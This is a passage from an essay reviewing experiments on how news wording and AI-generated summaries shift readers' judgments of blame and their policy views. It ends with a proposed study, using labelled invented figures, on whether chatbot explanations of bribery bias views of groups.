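Nearly everyone who read "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" understood that the police had killed the man, while readers of "died" were more likely to miss this. If the "officer-involved" wording softened readers' judgment, it probably did so by changing the emphasis rather than by hiding information.

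None of these versions explains why the officer fired, so the experiment doesn't compare personal and systemic explanations. But systemic explanations often leave out the person who acted. If the result also applies to them, a systemic explanation would reduce blame for the inspector most when it leaves out that he took the money. An auditor could check this by testing a version that cites the frozen pay and also states plainly that he took a bribe.

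### Rewriting the news about murdered women

Some news about femicide, the killing of women because they are women, places the cause in the victim. Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, contrast "Husband kills wife" with "Her love for him became fatal". They cite linguistic research in which people blamed the killer more after wording like the first and focused more on the victim after wording like the second.

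They also use ratings that 240 people gave to 400 sentences from Italian news. A program trained on such ratings could account for about 61% of the variation in how strongly a sentence seemed to blame the murderer, so perceived blame is fairly predictable from the text. But the sentences described different crimes and included different details, so the ratings, unlike the police experiment, can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts.

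Minnema and colleagues then tried using language models to rewrite sentences so that readers would hold the killer more responsible. GPT-3 did best overall when given carefully chosen examples. In a pilot with four raters, its sentences averaged 3.6 out of 10 for the killer's responsibility and 8.0 for similarity to the original. Another model, which had details of each crime such as the names and the weapon, scored 4.5 for responsibility but 3.6 for similarity.

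Four raters are too few for reliable averages, but one published example shows that a rewrite can introduce a false claim. A man had stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself. The original sentence quoted someone asking how people were supposed to feel after two deaths. GPT-3's version made the killer look more responsible by inventing a second murder. It said that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner.

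GPT-3 is outdated, but any attempt to even out explanations by rewriting them carries the same risk. A developer might ask a model to add context for group B's inspector, and the model might invent a pay freeze. Someone would need to check the rewritten explanations against the facts as well as count the causes in them.

### From blame to remedies

Readers can change their minds about who is to blame without changing their views on every remedy. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) surveyed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada about General Motors factory closings. Respondents readily shifted blame from the company to the government. The way the news presented the closings changed their views on trade policy, but not their support for unemployment benefits, retraining or education programmes. Likewise, a reader might accept that the city's neglect led to the bribe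 and still oppose higher pay for inspectors.

Springer and Harwood tried to trace how readers' views about who is responsible for a problem affect which remedies they support. They analysed answers from 197 students, most of whom had read an article that argued for abolishing Social Security, the American pension programme. Some versions told the story of a retired man who wanted to abolish it, and another argued the same case with statistics. The personal stories produced more support for abolition.

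One of the stories, about a 73-year-old chief executive who had retired by choice, made students more inclined to think that individuals should be responsible for their own retirement. That belief was associated with more negative attitudes to Social Security. A story about a 65-year-old who had to retire because of memory problems didn't have this effect. The reason is uncertain, since students considered the two men equally typical of older people. But the men differed in wealth and in how much choice they had, and either difference could affect whether readers draw a lesson about personal responsibility.

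Readers' existing values also affect how they respond. Nisbet describes an experiment by Shen and Edwards in which students read an article about welfare that emphasised either strict work requirements or harm to poor families and children. The article about work prompted more objections to welfare, particularly among students who already valued individualism. The article about harm had no comparable extra effect on students with humanitarian values.

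If explanations of crime work similarly, a personal explanation might persuade American readers more easily than a systemic one. Explaining every group's crimes as half personal and half systemic would still treat the groups alike, but it wouldn't leave readers halfway between the two explanations.

Other appeals may build more support for a systemic remedy than sympathy does. Nisbet reports that Meg Bostrom's research firm compared several ways of talking about low-wage work in a survey experiment with 3,205 Americans. Net support for policies was 4 to 11 points higher when the survey presented them as responsible economic planning than when it appealed to sympathy for the poor. An explanation of the bribe might therefore increase support for audits more by describing how the department works than by describing the inspector's hardship.

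### From one person to the group

Most evidence about readers' views of a whole group comes from studies of welfare coverage. Nisbet describes experiments by Gilliam in which white viewers who saw television news about Black mothers on welfare became more opposed to welfare spending. They were also more likely to endorse beliefs that Black people in general are lazy, undisciplined and prone to breaking the law.

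These welfare stories had effects well beyond the women in them, which gives some support to the worry that blaming a bribe on greed could confirm a prejudice about the inspector's group. But the stories differed from other news in subject as well as explanation, so it isn't clear that their explanations caused the harm.

Stories about individuals can in principle improve views of a group. Springer and Harwood expected that reading about a capable, independent older man would make students think better of older people, much as meeting one might. The results were more complicated, and again depended partly on whether the story increased belief in individual responsibility. The same text can thus affect opinions about a policy differently from opinions about the people it serves, so a study needs to measure both.

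### A chatbot's version of history

Most research on AI persuasion has used text written to persuade, such as propaganda or personalised arguments. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a case closer to everyday use, in which someone asks a chatbot what happened and gets an accurate but slanted answer.

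Researchers had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For the default version, GPT-4o took only the role of a historian and teacher. For two other versions, the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt.

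After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The average score was on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
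| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the usual spread of opinions. With a d of 0.14, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the liberal summaries, the figure would be 58%, so an ordinary request had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal slant. All three differences were statistically significant.

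Every participant read a summary before answering the questions, so the results can't show how far either source moved people from their original opinions. GPT-4o's default version may have made readers more liberal, or Wikipedia's may have made them more conservative. The summaries were accurate, but they may still have included different facts. For example, a true account of a strike can mention the workers' wages but not the disruption, or the reverse.

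The results by political outlook raise a further doubt about the default summaries' overall effect. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that they had none. Yet they can hardly have changed the overall average without changing opinions in at least one group. The effect may be real but too small to detect in each group separately, or the overall result may partly reflect chance.

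The effect was probably easier to find because few people knew about the events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, who had thought there was a good chance of finding nothing. He gives the same reason for the effect, and believes an account of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's opinion. The same may apply to crime. Most people who ask about a bribe in another city know nothing about the inspector, but they may have firm views about a famous terrorist attack.

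Karell also calls the effects modest and says they might accumulate as people keep using a chatbot, though this needs testing. Participants gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal slant to similar events, including race riots against Black people. Having participants read about a riot would have been a much closer test of how people react to explanations of a group's wrongdoing. But they read only about the strike and the student protests, and they answered questions about policy rather than about who was to blame.

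### Would a reader notice?

Users recognised a slant when a model argued against the death penalty, but that answer took one side of a familiar dispute. An explanation of why an inspector took a bribe doesn't look like an argument, so readers may find a slant in it harder to notice.

Most people also have no reason to ask the same question about a second group, so they would never compare the two explanations. They might therefore go on trusting a chatbot whose explanations had changed their view of a group.

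In the police experiment, participants who read the vaguer versions were less likely to think that the story portrayed the officer negatively, especially when it didn't mention a weapon. They evidently responded to how the story portrayed the officer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they noticed what the wording had left out, or would have trusted the source less if they had.

A general warning that "AI can be biased" might not help much, because readers still wouldn't know which cause an explanation had left out. Asking them a more specific question, such as "Would this explanation be the same for someone from another group?", might work better, but it could also make them suspicious of accurate explanations, since the facts sometimes do differ.

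### A direct test

None of these experiments varied both the cause of a wrong and the group of the person who did it. A direct test could have each participant read eight short chatbot answers, each about an inspector who took bribes, with four inspectors from group A and four from group B. Before each answer, participants would read a statement of facts that included both a personal motive and a failing by the city. The answers would differ in which cause they emphasised, but readers would know about both causes in every case.

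Everyone would read four personal and four systemic explanations. Participants would differ only in which group got which kind. At the end, they would read the facts of two new bribes, one by an inspector from each group, without any explanation, and rate how much each inspector was to blame. The cases would swap groups at random so that neither group always had the worse one. The results might look like these invented figures.

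| Explanations that participants read | Blame for A's new inspector (0–100) | Blame for B's new inspector (0–100) | Extra blame for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic for A, personal for B | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Personal for A, systemic for B | 69 | 65 | −4 |
| Half of each for both groups | 66 | 68 | 2 |

The even mix is the control. Its 2-point gap suggests that participants already judged group B slightly more harshly. The lopsided sets moved the gap by 6 points in either direction:

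effect = (8 − (−4)) / 2 = 6

The researchers could measure the remaining outcomes by asking participants to divide $100 between prosecuting corrupt inspectors and auditing permits, estimate how likely another inspector from each group is to take a bribe, and say whether they would use the chatbot again. They should also ask how much the city is to blame, because a systemic explanation may increase blame for the city without reducing blame for the inspector. They should wait until the end to ask whether participants noticed a difference between the groups, since the question itself would draw attention to it.

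Repeating the test with two invented nationalities would show whether lopsided explanations can create a prejudice as well as strengthen an old one. Some participants could get a warning beforehand, and all could answer the main questions again a month later. If the effect were as small as that of GPT-4o's default summaries, the test would need about 800 readers per set of explanations for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two sets.

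The explanations in this design are more lopsided than those of most real chatbots, which give some systemic causes for every group. If even these explanations had no effect, that would be fairly reassuring about milder differences, at least over eight answers. If they had a large effect, the researchers would need to repeat the test with answers from a real model, where 45% of the causes given for one group might be systemic, compared with 20% for the other.
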